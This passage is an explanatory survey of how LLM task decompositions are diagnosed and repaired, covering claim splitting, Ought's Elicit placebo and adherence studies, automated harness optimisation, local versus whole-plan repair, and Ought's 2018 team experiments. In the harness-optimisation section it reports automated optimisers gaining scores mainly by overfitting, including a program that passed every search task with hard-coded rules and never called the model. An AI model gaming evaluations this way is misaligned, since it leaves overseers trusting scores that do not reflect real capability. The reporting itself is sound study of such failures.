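Splitting clearly improved the score, by 6.3 points, only when the model received both the correct labels and the evidence matched to each subclaim. With matched evidence but no labels, the model scored slightly lower than it did without splitting. A real system has to find the correct labels itself, so the best score is an upper limit.

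Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on two existing claim datasets that have neither labels nor matched evidence for subclaims. Splitting lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8 on the dataset with claims from many fields and made no clear difference on the one about COVID-19.

Earlier results also vary. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which covers numerical claims, splitting helped most when the evidence conflicted, apparently because the system found better evidence for claims that were partly right.

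A simple model by Hu and colleagues explains much of this variation. They write *A*(*k*) for a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Splitting reduces the complexity from *k*ₒ to *k*_d, which makes each check easier, but every additional search for evidence can go wrong, and so can the split. If *e* is the chance of a search error without splitting and *E* is the combined chance of search and splitting errors, then splitting helps when

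*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*)

In a made-up example, the error rate is 5% without splitting and 15% with it. If a weak checker judges 60% of whole claims and 80% of subclaims correctly, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker judges 90% of whole claims and 94% of subclaims correctly, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 86% to 80%.

The researchers' measurements broadly fit this. Splitting claims from Wikipedia into the smallest facts raised a weak checker's accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. When the researchers lengthened the claims by adding the preceding sentences, the stronger checker did slightly better with splitting than without. In a test with texts of up to nine sentences, the best results never required more subclaims than the text had sentences.

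Correcting the splits can recover much of the lost accuracy. Splitting ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions into the smallest facts had lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. Hu and colleagues then had a model identify the faults in each split and rewrite it, which raised accuracy to 67.0%. Most of that gain made up for the earlier loss, and the corrected system was only 1.7 points more accurate than one that never split the answers.

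## Repair by a developer who has the correct answers

The most detailed record of people repairing splits comes from Ought's work on Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about academic papers. Reppert and colleagues call their method *iterated decomposition*. A developer works through these steps:

1. Write a minimal split, such as "find the most relevant paragraph, then answer from it".
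2. Run it on papers with gold answers.
3. Mark the outputs as right or wrong.
4. Inspect the traces of the failures to find the step that went wrong.
5. Refine that step, perhaps by splitting it further or rewording its prompt, and go back to step 2.

The developer stops when the system works well enough or when time or money runs out.

For the medical papers, two paid workers each wrote an answer, and a trusted Ought worker then produced the final gold answer, usually after substantial changes. The developers still found and corrected occasional errors in these answers while grading.

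The system's workers were language models, and they were only partly isolated. Each saw a small part of the paper, but its subquestion often repeated the parent question, as in "Based on the paragraph, did the paper use a placebo?" The developers were therefore mainly repairing how the system divided the text.

### Reading a trace

The developers built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to find failing steps. It records the functions a program calls, with their inputs and outputs. One view shows the calls as a tree, in the order they ran, and another shows them as a table that the developer can sort and filter. A third view shows everything about one call, including the exact prompt. Colours mark the text that the program inserted into the prompt, which helps the developer tell whether the fault is in the wording of the instruction or in the inserted text.

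Suppose the system gives a wrong answer about a placebo. The developer opens the top of the tree and reads the paragraph that the selection step passed to the answering step. If the paragraph contains the correct answer, the answering step failed; otherwise, selection did. Unlike oracle substitution, this check requires no reruns.

A trace shows what each step received, but not what it should have received. For the invented drug-trial paper, the trace would show paragraph 12 going in and "a syrup" coming out, which looks fine. The developer knows something is wrong only because the gold answer is "no placebo", and still has to find paragraph 31 in the paper.

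### The placebo study

Elicit's original system had two steps. A small model ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and then the language model text-davinci-002 answered using only the top-ranked paragraph. The developers tested the system on 48 trials, 20 of which used a placebo. It classified 34 of the 48 trials correctly (71%). That is a weak result, since always answering "no placebo" would have been correct for 28 trials (58%).

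In all 14 errors, the system missed a placebo, and Reppert and colleagues traced every error to the selection step. In ten of them, the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without describing it. For a trial of vitamin C, for example, the selected paragraph compared the vitamin C and placebo groups' results, but the paper described the placebo, an infusion of dextrose in water, elsewhere. The answering step arguably contributed to these four errors too, because a comparison with a placebo group is good evidence that the trial used a placebo.

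The developers then wrote a new split with two routes to the answer. The first route copied how they read papers themselves, which was to look for the trial's *arms* (the groups that receive different treatments) and check whether one of them got a placebo. The system listed the arms, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo and whether participants could tell which arm they were in.

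The second route checked each paragraph separately. It returned "no" if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo. Otherwise, it returned "yes" if the answer for at least one paragraph was "yes". The system's final answer was "yes" if one route returned "yes" and the other didn't contradict it.

| Method | Correct classifications (48 trials) | Correct descriptions (20 placebos) |
|---|---|---|
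| Original system | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits into one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| New split | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The traces showed that almost all of the improvement in classification came from the second route. Each time the first route identified a likely placebo arm, it also flagged that participants could perhaps have worked out their group, so it returned "unclear". This happened even in an antibiotic trial where the description of the placebo arm mentioned an identical bottle. Without the traces, the developers could easily have credited their own reasoning with the rise to 98%.

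The second route would also give the correct answer for the invented paper. The worker with paragraph 31 would answer "no", which overrides the "yes" from paragraph 12, so no worker has to read both paragraphs. But the rule is fragile, because if each of 40 workers wrongly answered "no" 1% of the time, the system would miss about a third of all placebos. Allowing workers to answer "unclear" probably kept such mistakes rare. The rule could also fail on a paper that reports one open-label trial and one with a placebo.

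Because the second route did so well, the developers tried a much simpler rule. It classifies a trial as having no placebo if the paper contains words like "open-label". Otherwise, it searches for words like "placebo" and returns the first matching sentence as the description. If it finds neither, it returns "no placebo". The rule classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly, only two fewer than the new split, though it relies on what the developers had learned from reading such papers. It described only 2 of the 20 placebos correctly. It would presumably also misclassify the waiting-list trial, since that paper mentions a placebo only to say there wasn't one.

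Details of a placebo are often scattered across a paper. Descriptions improved because the new system ranked paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, then answered from several of the best. It described 13 of the 20 placebos correctly, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The original system found only six placebos and described five of them correctly, so its main problem was finding them. The new system found at least 19, and most of its remaining failures were poor descriptions.

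These scores may be somewhat too high. Reppert and colleagues designed the split while reading a separate set of papers, but the 14 misclassified trials and 15 failed descriptions in their diagnosis exactly match the original system's errors on the test set. They evidently examined the test errors at some point, and if that was before they finished the new split, the test was not entirely fair.

### The adherence study

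The second task was to identify the trials in a paper, the arms of each trial, and the *adherence* in each arm, meaning how well its participants kept to the treatment. A treatment can look ineffective because few people followed it. The test set had 135 arms, but the papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of them. Replying "not mentioned" every time would therefore have scored 59%, more than the original system's 53%.

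The original system gave 64 wrong answers about adherence. In 51 of them, it replied that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and in all 51 cases the selected paragraph didn't contain the answer. When the developers replaced the selection step with an oracle and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%.

Diagnosis traced 80% of the errors to selection, but perfect selection removed only about half of them, because the answering step still made mistakes when it had the right text. Inspecting a trace is a good way to find the first error, but measuring how much a repair helps requires a rerun.

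The developers first improved selection by fine-tuning small models on labelled paragraphs. This worked well but required data for each new task, so they looked for a method that didn't. They gave text-davinci-002 the question and one paragraph, and measured how readily it would reply, "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The score for a paragraph is

exp((1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier text))

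where *t* is the number of tokens in that reply and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token *x*ᵢ, given everything before it. The result is an average probability per token. A paragraph about the trial's funding might score 0.9, and one reporting that three patients dropped out might score 0.4. The system kept every paragraph that scored below a threshold, in the order of the paper. For adherence, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs it found from 9% to 76%, partly because the original system could select only one.

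Accuracy on adherence rose to 61%, which closed only a third of the gap to the 77% reached with the oracle. The traces now suggested that the problem was in the answering step, which often gave the wrong amount of detail. For one paper, it reported good compliance in both groups but left out that patients took in about 400 kcal a day from the supplement. The developers added worked examples to its prompt, each with an excerpt and an expert's answer, and accuracy rose to 70%.

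| Version | Trials | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection, then a second look to drop unneeded paragraphs | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection, with decontextualised paragraphs | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| New selection, with worked examples for the answering step | 70% | 86% | 70% |

The final system made 40 errors on adherence, down from 64, and the mix of errors changed. False replies of "not mentioned" fell from 51 to 18. But the number of times the system reported adherence when the paper had no such information rose from 6 to 12, and four answers addressed the wrong question. One said that the participants were sober at the start and watched a documentary about South Africa. The system now passed more text to the answering step, which gave that step more chances to pick out something irrelevant.

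Reppert and colleagues calculate that a rise from 53% to 70% would be unlikely to happen by chance (*p* = 0.006). They acknowledge that the calculation treats the 135 answers as independent although many came from the same papers, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker. They also compared seven versions on the test set, which tends to make the best one look better than it is.

### Did decontextualisation help?

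Some selected paragraphs named the arms without saying which trial they belonged to, so the developers had a model add the missing context in square brackets, using earlier text from the paper. They spot-checked these additions but did not measure their accuracy.

Adding decontextualisation to the new selection step raised accuracy on trials from 55% to 65%, but lowered it from 78% to 75% on arms and from 61% to 54% on adherence. Reppert and colleagues instead compare the results with those of the original system, which makes decontextualisation look very helpful for trials (40% to 65%) and arms (55% to 75%). Those differences also include the effect of the new selection step.

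Decontextualising plausibly helped on trials because a reader often needs earlier text to know which trial a paragraph is about. Passages about adherence were mostly clear already, and the developers found that the added text made them more confusing. The drop for arms is small enough to be due to chance. A supervisor would probably do better to decontextualise only the passages that a worker reports as unclear.

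### Questions about language-processing papers

The developers then tried their methods on 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions about papers on natural language processing. The original system got 38% right. The new selection step raised this to 55%, and adding worked examples raised it to 69%. Dropping unneeded paragraphs after selection didn't help here either.

The developers reused the selection method unchanged, including its threshold. They also reused the technique of giving worked examples, but had to replace the medical examples with questions and answers from QASPER. They did not try the placebo split, which is of no use for papers without trial arms.

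This is the best evidence that the repairs did not just overfit a few medical papers. With a sample of only 100, though, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 77%.

### What the three studies leave open

In all three studies, much of the improvement came from getting the right text to the model. On QASPER, better selection accounted for 17 of the 31 points gained, and worked examples for the other 14. Both changes kept the same decomposition, in which the system selected text and then answered from it.

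The results are hard to apply to current models because the developers used text-davinci-002, which could take in only 4,096 tokens, so a long paper didn't fit into one prompt. Today's models can take in the whole paper at once, so a single prompt would be a much stronger baseline than the one that scored 69% on placebos.

It is also unclear how much the traces contributed. They clearly helped the developers understand their system, but nobody refined the same system without traces. The developers also always had the correct answer. They could recognise a false "not mentioned" because somebody had already read the paper and found the passage. The studies don't show whether the developers would have noticed the same faults on papers that nobody had read.

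### Handing the loop to a coding agent

Ought (2023) announced in September that it had turned Elicit into a separate company. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Ought still lists ICE on its page of public code.

Reppert and colleagues expected language models to write the splits, analyse the errors and make the repairs once they could operate the debugging tools. Coding agents now do much of this. Researchers call it *harness optimisation*. The harness is everything around a model that determines how it works on a task, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. A decomposition written as a program is part of the harness.

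*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that rewords prompts automatically. A model reads the traces of a few runs, along with their scores and feedback, and rewrites the instructions for one step. If the score on those tasks improves, the system keeps the new version as a candidate. It works on the steps in rotation instead of diagnosing which one is at fault, and it can't add or reorder steps.

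*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent more freedom. The agent can read the code, scores and traces of every earlier version, and it decides what went wrong and whether to make a small edit or rewrite the program. A typical run tests about 60 versions in a few hours. The researchers think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a repair. A system that searches Wikipedia twice needed information about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Its second search repeated the question, and in 128 runs it never found the page on the producer, George Litto. After the automated repair, the second search used what the first had found, which is the same repair as filling an earlier answer into a later subquestion. The system then found the page in 125 of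 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. On the hardest questions, however, the repaired systems solved hardly any that the original had failed in all 128 attempts.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the agent does better when it can read the traces, which Ought did not test. On a text-classification task, the median version scored 50.0% when the agent could read the traces, 34.9% when it got summaries instead, and 34.6% when it got only scores and code. The difference is large, but these scores come from the same examples that guided the search.

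Other evidence is less favourable to reading traces. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five frontier models improve harnesses for four tasks. The models requested a full trace in only 7 of 180 runs, and runs in which they spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to produce smaller gains. The link with smaller gains is only a correlation, and short summaries of each case may have been enough for these tasks.

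Their results also suggest that Ought's original system, which answered from a single paragraph, was easy to improve. On a set of questions for general assistants, the models closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from a program that did nothing, but only 2% when they started from a working research agent.

Automated repairs often fail, and even those that raise the score can be useless elsewhere. *VERSE* (2026) includes notes from an optimiser whose untested predictions about which tasks an edit would fix were correct only 0 to 16% of the time. About half of the improvements in a single run disappeared on a rerun.

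*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 cases in which automated optimisation had clearly raised the score. On average, it attributed at least 54% of the gain to overfitting, meaning tricks that work only on that test, and another 14% to using more computation. One optimised program for simulated household tasks solved every task in its search set without calling the language model. It consisted of 503 lines of fixed rules, including a list of where 47 kinds of object are likely to be. Like Ought's keyword rule, it used regularities in the examples to replace the model. Ought's developers knew they were writing such a rule, but someone who saw only this program's perfect score would think the agent had improved.

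A fair test therefore has to use new tasks and give the alternative method the same amount of computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that automated optimisation did no better than simpler methods with equal computation on a set of command-line tasks. However, optimising the harness separately for each task beat the simpler search by 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

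People still supply the test cases and a way to score them, and they may also decide which repairs to use. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a phone assistant whose developers use AI to diagnose recorded failures, with "incorrect task decomposition" as one of the categories. The system never applies a repair to the live assistant by itself.

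## Repair by language models: changing one step or rewriting the plan

A system that has to repair its own plan in the middle of a task usually has no gold answer to check against, unlike a developer, who can test each change between runs on tasks with gold answers. The system needs some other sign that the plan has failed, and then has to choose between changing one part and rewriting the whole plan. Experiments from the last two years have found that each option works better under some conditions.

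### Splitting the question again

*ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system that rewrites its whole decomposition when the final answer fails a check. The system searches Wikipedia and first tries to answer the question without splitting it. If that doesn't work, a model splits the question into subquestions, and the system inserts each answer into the subquestions that need it. The model that answers a subquestion also receives the earlier subquestions and their answers, so each subquestion is only partly isolated from the others.

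Another step checks whether the retrieved passages support the final answer. If they don't, the repair begins:

1. A model reads the trace and names the most likely cause of the failure.
2. It writes instructions for splitting the question better.
3. The splitter follows these instructions and writes new subquestions.
4. The system answers the new subquestions and checks the result again.

For the question about which port the Korean immigrants left first, a useful instruction would be to ask about the order of the journey instead of the years. The system runs this loop at most three times and stops as soon as an answer passes the check.

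On 200 questions from MuSiQue, ComposeRAG got 37.5% right without the repair loop and 41.5% right with up to three repairs, a gain of eight questions, according to a GPT-4o judge. Splitting the questions in the first place helped far more, raising accuracy from 19.5% to 36.0%. The experiment varied the number of repairs but didn't include plain reruns, so some of the eight-question gain may be due to having another try.

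Accuracy was sharply lower on questions where the system produced more than 6,000 tokens across all its attempts. Wu and colleagues think this is mainly because those questions were harder, though the reasoning may also have drifted.

### Five ways to change a plan

A question-answering system can start over when a plan fails, because looking up the same fact twice does no harm. An agent that acts in a house or a bank may already have carried out half of its plan, so researchers have looked for ways to repair only the part that failed.

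*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2027) builds plans from *skills*, reusable procedures such as finding or heating an object. Each skill lists what must be true before it can run (its preconditions) and what should be true afterwards (its postconditions). Links between skills record which skill supplies something another needs. The system checks the conditions as it carries out the plan, so it can identify which step failed and how.

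In one example, an agent in a simulated house has to heat a potato and put it on a countertop. It plans to find the potato, pick it up, heat it in the microwave and put it down. Heating fails because the microwave is closed. The system inserts a step to open the microwave, then tries again and finishes the task in eight steps.

Inserting a step is one of five operations, and the type of failure determines which one the system tries first. The table applies all five to the potato and to the drug-trial question. The closed microwave case comes from Xia and colleagues, and the other cases are invented.

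| Operation | When it applies | Heating the potato | The drug-trial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a prerequisite | Something the step needs is missing | The microwave is closed, so open it first | Ask whether the trial had a placebo before asking what it was |
| Rebind | The step is right but has the wrong inputs | The potato is on another countertop, so look there | Give the worker paragraph 31 instead of paragraph 20 |
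| Substitute | The step doesn't achieve what it should | The microwave doesn't heat the potato, so use the stove | Replace "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?" with "What did the control group receive?" |
| Rewire | The order or the links are wrong | The plan puts the potato down before heating it, so swap the steps | Pass the answer from paragraph 31 to the worker who reads paragraph 12 |
| Bypass | Later steps already have what they need | The potato is already hot, so skip the heating | An earlier answer says what the control group received, so don't ask again |

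A repair can change at most three steps and five links near the failure, and it must not change finished steps that the failure didn't affect. A substitute must produce everything that later steps rely on. If local repair fails, the system replans the whole task once. If that fails too, it drops the plan and chooses one action at a time.

Xia and colleagues tested these repairs with the model DeepSeek V3.2 on simulated household tasks and science experiments. The full system scored 80.6 out of 100 on the household tasks and 84.9 on the experiments. With the same number of attempts, a version that replanned everything after each failure scored 77.4 and 81.8. Local repair recovered from 84% of the failures in which a precondition wasn't met, compared with 62% for replanning.

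The researchers also conclude that replanning everything is worse than no repair at all, because a version without local repair scored 78.6 and 82.9. But that version still replanned or dropped the plan after a failure, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a system leaves failures alone.

### Rewriting a subgoal or a connected group of steps

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) repairs a somewhat larger unit. A model divides a household task into two to five subgoals and writes the steps for each. When a step fails, the system works out the current state from the steps completed so far and finds the failed step's subgoal. The model then rewrites only the remaining steps of that subgoal. In the potato example, it would rewrite the remaining heating steps and keep the plan for putting the potato down.

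A program of about 250 lines checks the new steps against fixed rules. For example, the agent must have found an object and have its hands free before it can pick anything up. If the new steps break a rule, the model gets one chance to correct them.

The researchers caused one failure in each simulated task and compared SAGE with methods that replan everything. Every method recovered every time, but SAGE needed 1.18 model calls per recovery on average, while the others needed between 2.87 and 3.71. Overall, however, SAGE used about seven times as many tokens as a planner that writes its whole plan in one call.

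GraSP and SAGE both start repairs at the step that visibly fails, but an earlier mistake may have caused the failure. Suppose a planner picks the wrong paragraph early on and five later steps use the result. The last of these may look the worst, but correcting it leaves the other four wrong. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) therefore presents ReCore, a method that selects a small group of connected steps to repair together.

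Their argument begins with how errors spread. A step can have a wrong result, or it can have a wrong dependency, such as using the answer from paragraph 12 where it needs the one from paragraph 31. Suppose that errors in results multiply by *r* from one planning step to the next and errors in dependencies by *d*, while *p* and *q* measure how strongly each kind of error causes the other. In the long run, this model has the errors multiplying at each step by

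(*r* + *d* + √((*r* − *d*)² + 4*pq*)) / 2

Two kinds of error that would each shrink on their own can grow when each causes the other. If *r* and *d* are both 0.8 and neither kind of error causes the other, errors shrink to about a tenth of their original size after ten steps. If *r* and *d* stay at 0.8 but *p* and *q* are both 0.3, errors grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and are about 2.6 times as large after ten steps.

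ReCore starts from steps that have large errors and strong links to other steps. It then adds neighbouring steps, favouring those whose correction would most reduce the growth of errors. It stops when the group reaches a fixed size or no further step would help, then gives only this group to a language model.

On artificial plans averaging about 26 steps, ReCore selected about eight. GPT-4o-mini identified the step that caused the failure in 50% of cases when given only these steps, and in 24% when given the whole plan. Song and Cai also simulated repairs by correcting the errors in the selected steps and letting the remaining errors spread. After 32 further steps, the average error was 6.3 with ReCore and 185 when they corrected only the step with the largest error.

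These artificial plans suit the method because the researchers planted errors in early steps and let them spread along the links, much as they assumed in their model. No agent carried out the repaired plans. ReCore also normally needs an error score for every step, which a supervisor without gold answers rarely has. In 80% of 30 failed runs from Who&When, which have no such scores, ReCore's selection included the step that people had marked as the mistake. This result is encouraging, but it tests only the selection, not the repair.

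### When rewriting everything works better

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting the whole plan worked much better than changing part of it. Three models each wrote plans for 200 questions. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote 51 plans that had the right format but incomplete or incorrect content. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then stood in for a human supervisor. It either gave feedback on the whole plan, which the planner rewrote, or selected one part and gave feedback only on that.

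Going by the published success rates, feedback on the whole plan repaired 20 of the 51 plans, and feedback on a selected part repaired one. The faults arose naturally. Most were broken links between steps, or inputs that didn't match the outputs of earlier steps, and many plans had several interconnected faults. With targeted feedback, the supervisor also has to find the fault before it can describe a repair, and language models are often bad at finding faults.

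GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the three planners, wrote only five faulty plans. Newer models may therefore leave much less to repair, though the remaining faults could be harder to find.

He and colleagues also planted single faults in sound plans and gave the planner correct feedback about the right part. For 50 maths problems, they then carried out the revised plans and counted correct answers:

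| Repair that the plan needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | Selected part rewritten with the whole plan in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to a different worker | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Rewriting only the selected part worked about as well as rewriting the whole plan when the fault was in a single step or a simple sequence. It did very badly when the repair had to change how several steps fit together. Showing the model the whole plan helped in those cases, but when a step was missing, it closed less than half of the gap with rewriting everything.

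GraSP repairs missing steps well, but its agent has information that the planner in the experiment by He and colleagues lacked. When GraSP's agent finds the microwave closed, the unmet condition shows what the plan lacks and where it belongs. The planner in the other experiment rewrote a few steps without such a signal, and it had to keep their connections to the rest of the plan unchanged.

The choice between local repair and rewriting the plan also depends on the number of faults. In a made-up example, a system finds any given fault 80% of the time and correctly fixes 90% of the faults it finds. It repairs a plan with one fault 72% of the time, one with two faults 52% of the time and one with three 37% of the time. If rewriting everything works 60% of the time regardless of the number of faults, local repair is better only when the plan has one fault.

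Local repair should therefore work better than rewriting the whole plan when the failed step is known, the rest of the plan is sound, and the agent has already done work that would be hard or impossible to undo. A full rewrite should work better if the faults are spread out or the planner has misunderstood the task. If one worker in the drug-trial example received the wrong paragraph, the supervisor can send the right one. But if all 40 workers are answering "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?", correcting one subquestion would barely help, and the supervisor has to return to the parent question.

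People don't necessarily choose the better way to repair a plan. In a study with 13 participants, He and colleagues found that some avoided whole-plan feedback because they feared it would ruin a plan that mostly worked. One compared it to "rolling a dice". Participants got the right answer in 37 of 52 tasks with a simple version of the software, which offered whole-plan feedback and manual editing, and in 33 of 52 with a version that added targeted feedback and tools for merging and splitting steps. With so few tasks, the difference may be due to chance, but the extra tools didn't bring a large improvement.

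### From a diagnosis to a repair

Finding the faulty step doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will go better. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasonably accurate fault location led to a repair in only a small fraction of runs. Its own experiments suggest that this is partly because agents forget or ignore the diagnosis.

One study examined agents that handle simulated customer requests. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left the amount out of its deposit request, so the deposit failed and the agent couldn't close the account. Adding the amount would have been a simple rebinding, but when the agent tried to repair the failure itself, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty request.

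AgentTether gives the agent a diagnosis before it tries again. The researchers followed 173 such reruns and recorded when the agent first disobeyed an instruction in the diagnosis, for example by using a tool it was supposed to avoid. After five steps, 71% of the runs had followed every instruction, and by step 13 only half had. The measure is strict, since a single violation counts against the run from then on, even if it does no harm. But the decline fits the idea that a message at the beginning of a long task gradually loses its influence.

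The full system therefore also watches the rerun and reminds the agent when it drifts. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 83 banking tasks that an agent running on Qwen3.7-max had failed. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of repaired tasks:

| What the agent received | Tasks repaired, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Another try without a diagnosis | 22 |
| A diagnosis before the rerun | 39 |
| A diagnosis and corrections during the rerun | 49 |

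The diagnosis repaired 17 more tasks than plain retries did. Reminders during the run repaired another ten, but 34 tasks still failed.

Using the diagnosis to split the task into new subquestions may avoid part of this problem, because an isolated worker then doesn't have to remember advice about an earlier failure. But the new subquestions help only if the diagnosis was right, and whoever combines the answers still has to use them correctly.

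### What tells the system to start

GraSP found the closed microwave by checking the preconditions for heating before it ran that step. On the household tasks, about four in five of its checks used a success signal or other machine-readable information, so no language model had to judge the result.

A wrong answer to a question usually produces no such signal. A supervisor who knew that the drug-trial split had failed could apply any of the five operations to it, but would have no signal like the closed microwave to help choose among them.

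ComposeRAG decides whether to start a repair by checking whether the evidence supports the answer. This catches answers the model made up, but it can miss a wrong answer that a passage supports. If the search has returned only paragraph 12, the check might well accept the syrup, and the repair would never start.

The check can also reject correct answers. Wu and colleagues looked at questions that Search-o1 answered correctly and their own system didn't. About 18% of those correct answers had no direct support in the text Search-o1 had retrieved. A system that requires direct support will keep trying to repair answers like these.

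AgentTether starts a repair only after a run fails, and these experiments used the benchmark's scores to identify failed runs. A bank would seldom have such a score for every request, so it would have to wait for a complaint or compare the account's final state with what the customer wanted.

A system without gold answers can still start a repair when a worker reports that a subquestion is unclear, when an answer changes with more context, or when a round-trip check like Hi-Q's fails. Each signal reveals only some bad splits, so a system that relies on one signal will leave the remaining bad splits unrepaired.

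### How repeated repair can do harm

An unnecessary repair can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its checker rejects half of the 400 wrong answers. Rerunning these 200 corrects 20% of them, a gain of 40. If the checker also rejects 10% of the correct answers, and rerunning makes 20% of those wrong, the system loses 12 correct answers, for a net gain of 28. If the checker instead rejects 40% of the correct answers, the system loses 48, for a net loss of 8.

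Repairs can also break sound steps. In the experiment with planted faults, rewriting the whole plan left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average, so the participants' fear of ruining a plan seems somewhat exaggerated. But the risk grows with the number of steps. If a rewrite has a 2% chance of altering each of 20 sound steps, it will alter at least one of them about a third of the time.

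GraSP limits this damage by protecting finished steps. AgentTether keeps a record of what earlier attempts fixed and what remains wrong, because an agent may correct one mistake and bring back another. A supervisor repairing a set of subquestions could similarly keep the answers that passed their checks and re-ask only the subquestions whose wording or evidence has changed.

Repeated repair also gives a wrong answer more chances to get past the checker. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers, and a system makes one attempt and up to three repairs. If every attempt is wrong and the checker's mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance that one will pass and the system will stop and report it.

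GraSP's results suggest that a run can pass every check and still do poorly on the task. On simulated online shopping tasks, 82% of its runs ended with every check satisfied, but the average score over all runs was 46.2 out of 100. The runs that passed every check therefore averaged at most about 56, and that assumes the other 18% scored zero. These were also the tasks on which GraSP relied most on text and a model's judgement to check its steps.

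SAGE's rule checker has a similar limit, since an agent can follow every rule about picking up objects and still bring the wrong one. On an independent set of 305 household tasks, the checker made the plans of two small models easier to carry out but no more likely to achieve the right goal.

Some checkers are so poor that a repair loop should not use them. Bui and colleagues report that an automatic test of whether a plan had achieved its goal gave known-correct plans a score of only 8%. A system that relied on this test would have kept rewriting plans that already worked. They therefore evaluated their rule checker by the share of steps the simulator accepted. Adding the checker to a planner that had none raised this share by about 11 percentage points. The checker had no access to the simulator's results, so the system couldn't have raised the share just by learning to satisfy the checker.

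## Experiments with teams in which each person sees only a part

Most of the repairs described so far relied on a developer or program with access to the whole plan. In 2018, Ought ran two series of experiments in which no participant had time to work through a whole task. They had to split the task, do the work and catch the mistakes while each dealt with only a small part.

### Ninety seconds per question

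Ought's web app Mosaic showed each participant one *workspace* at a time. Each workspace contained a question, which the participant could answer or break into subquestions for other people's workspaces. The answers to those subquestions came back to help with the original question. That question might itself have been another person's subquestion, and the participant might not have known what it was for.

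Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) had proposed such sessions as a low-effort way to learn how much harder it is to split questions when each person sees only a part than when one person does the whole breakdown. A human manager was meant to assign the questions, but this proved too difficult, so Ought added an automatic scheduler. It spread the work across the main questions and made sure people answered subquestions before the questions that depended on them.

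Ought then held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and they generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the participants solved only a few of those they attempted. In the second session, they shared five questions, so each could get at most two hours of work in total, even with no time spent on discussion. Ought thought the participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

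A short time limit can multiply the work. Suppose a question takes ten minutes of thought and each participant has 90 seconds. If reading the workspace and writing a clear reply take 60 seconds, 30 seconds remain for thinking, so the team needs 20 workspaces, or half an hour of work. If reading and writing take 80 seconds, the team needs 60 workspaces, or an hour and a half.

### Limiting text instead of time

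Ought concluded that the 90-second limit forced people to split questions, but that the "frantic action" it caused might make the problem harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Participants would still have to split the question, because 400 characters is about 70 words, much less than a typical SAT passage, but they could think for as long as they liked.

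A limit on text is also closer than a time limit to isolation in factored reasoning, which restricts what workers see. Time limits make bad answers harder to diagnose, because the participant may have needed either a better subquestion or more time.

To save time, Ought also used participants it called oracles, who had full background information and no limits. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, leaving the more informative ones to the isolated participants. This is sensible, but it could hide some bad splits, since an oracle may unknowingly fill in what a vague subquestion leaves out.

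The sessions also showed that participants needed shared norms. Each workspace came with a time budget, and its user could pass part of it on with a subquestion. Someone who received five minutes might be expected to use all of it, or to return what they couldn't use well. Either rule might work, but whoever writes the subquestion needs to know which one the others follow. Participants proposed norms in a shared document but didn't yet follow them consistently. Ought therefore wanted mostly the same people to return each time, so that they could get better at splitting questions and improve their strategies together.

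Participants also discussed problems and strategies in a chat during the sessions. This probably helped them improve their splits, but it means the team was not learning entirely in isolation.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, later explained that its early experiments were meant to get feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week. Ought was reluctant to conclude anything about factored cognition itself, except that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It thought that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably, but that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

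### Programming in ten-minute turns

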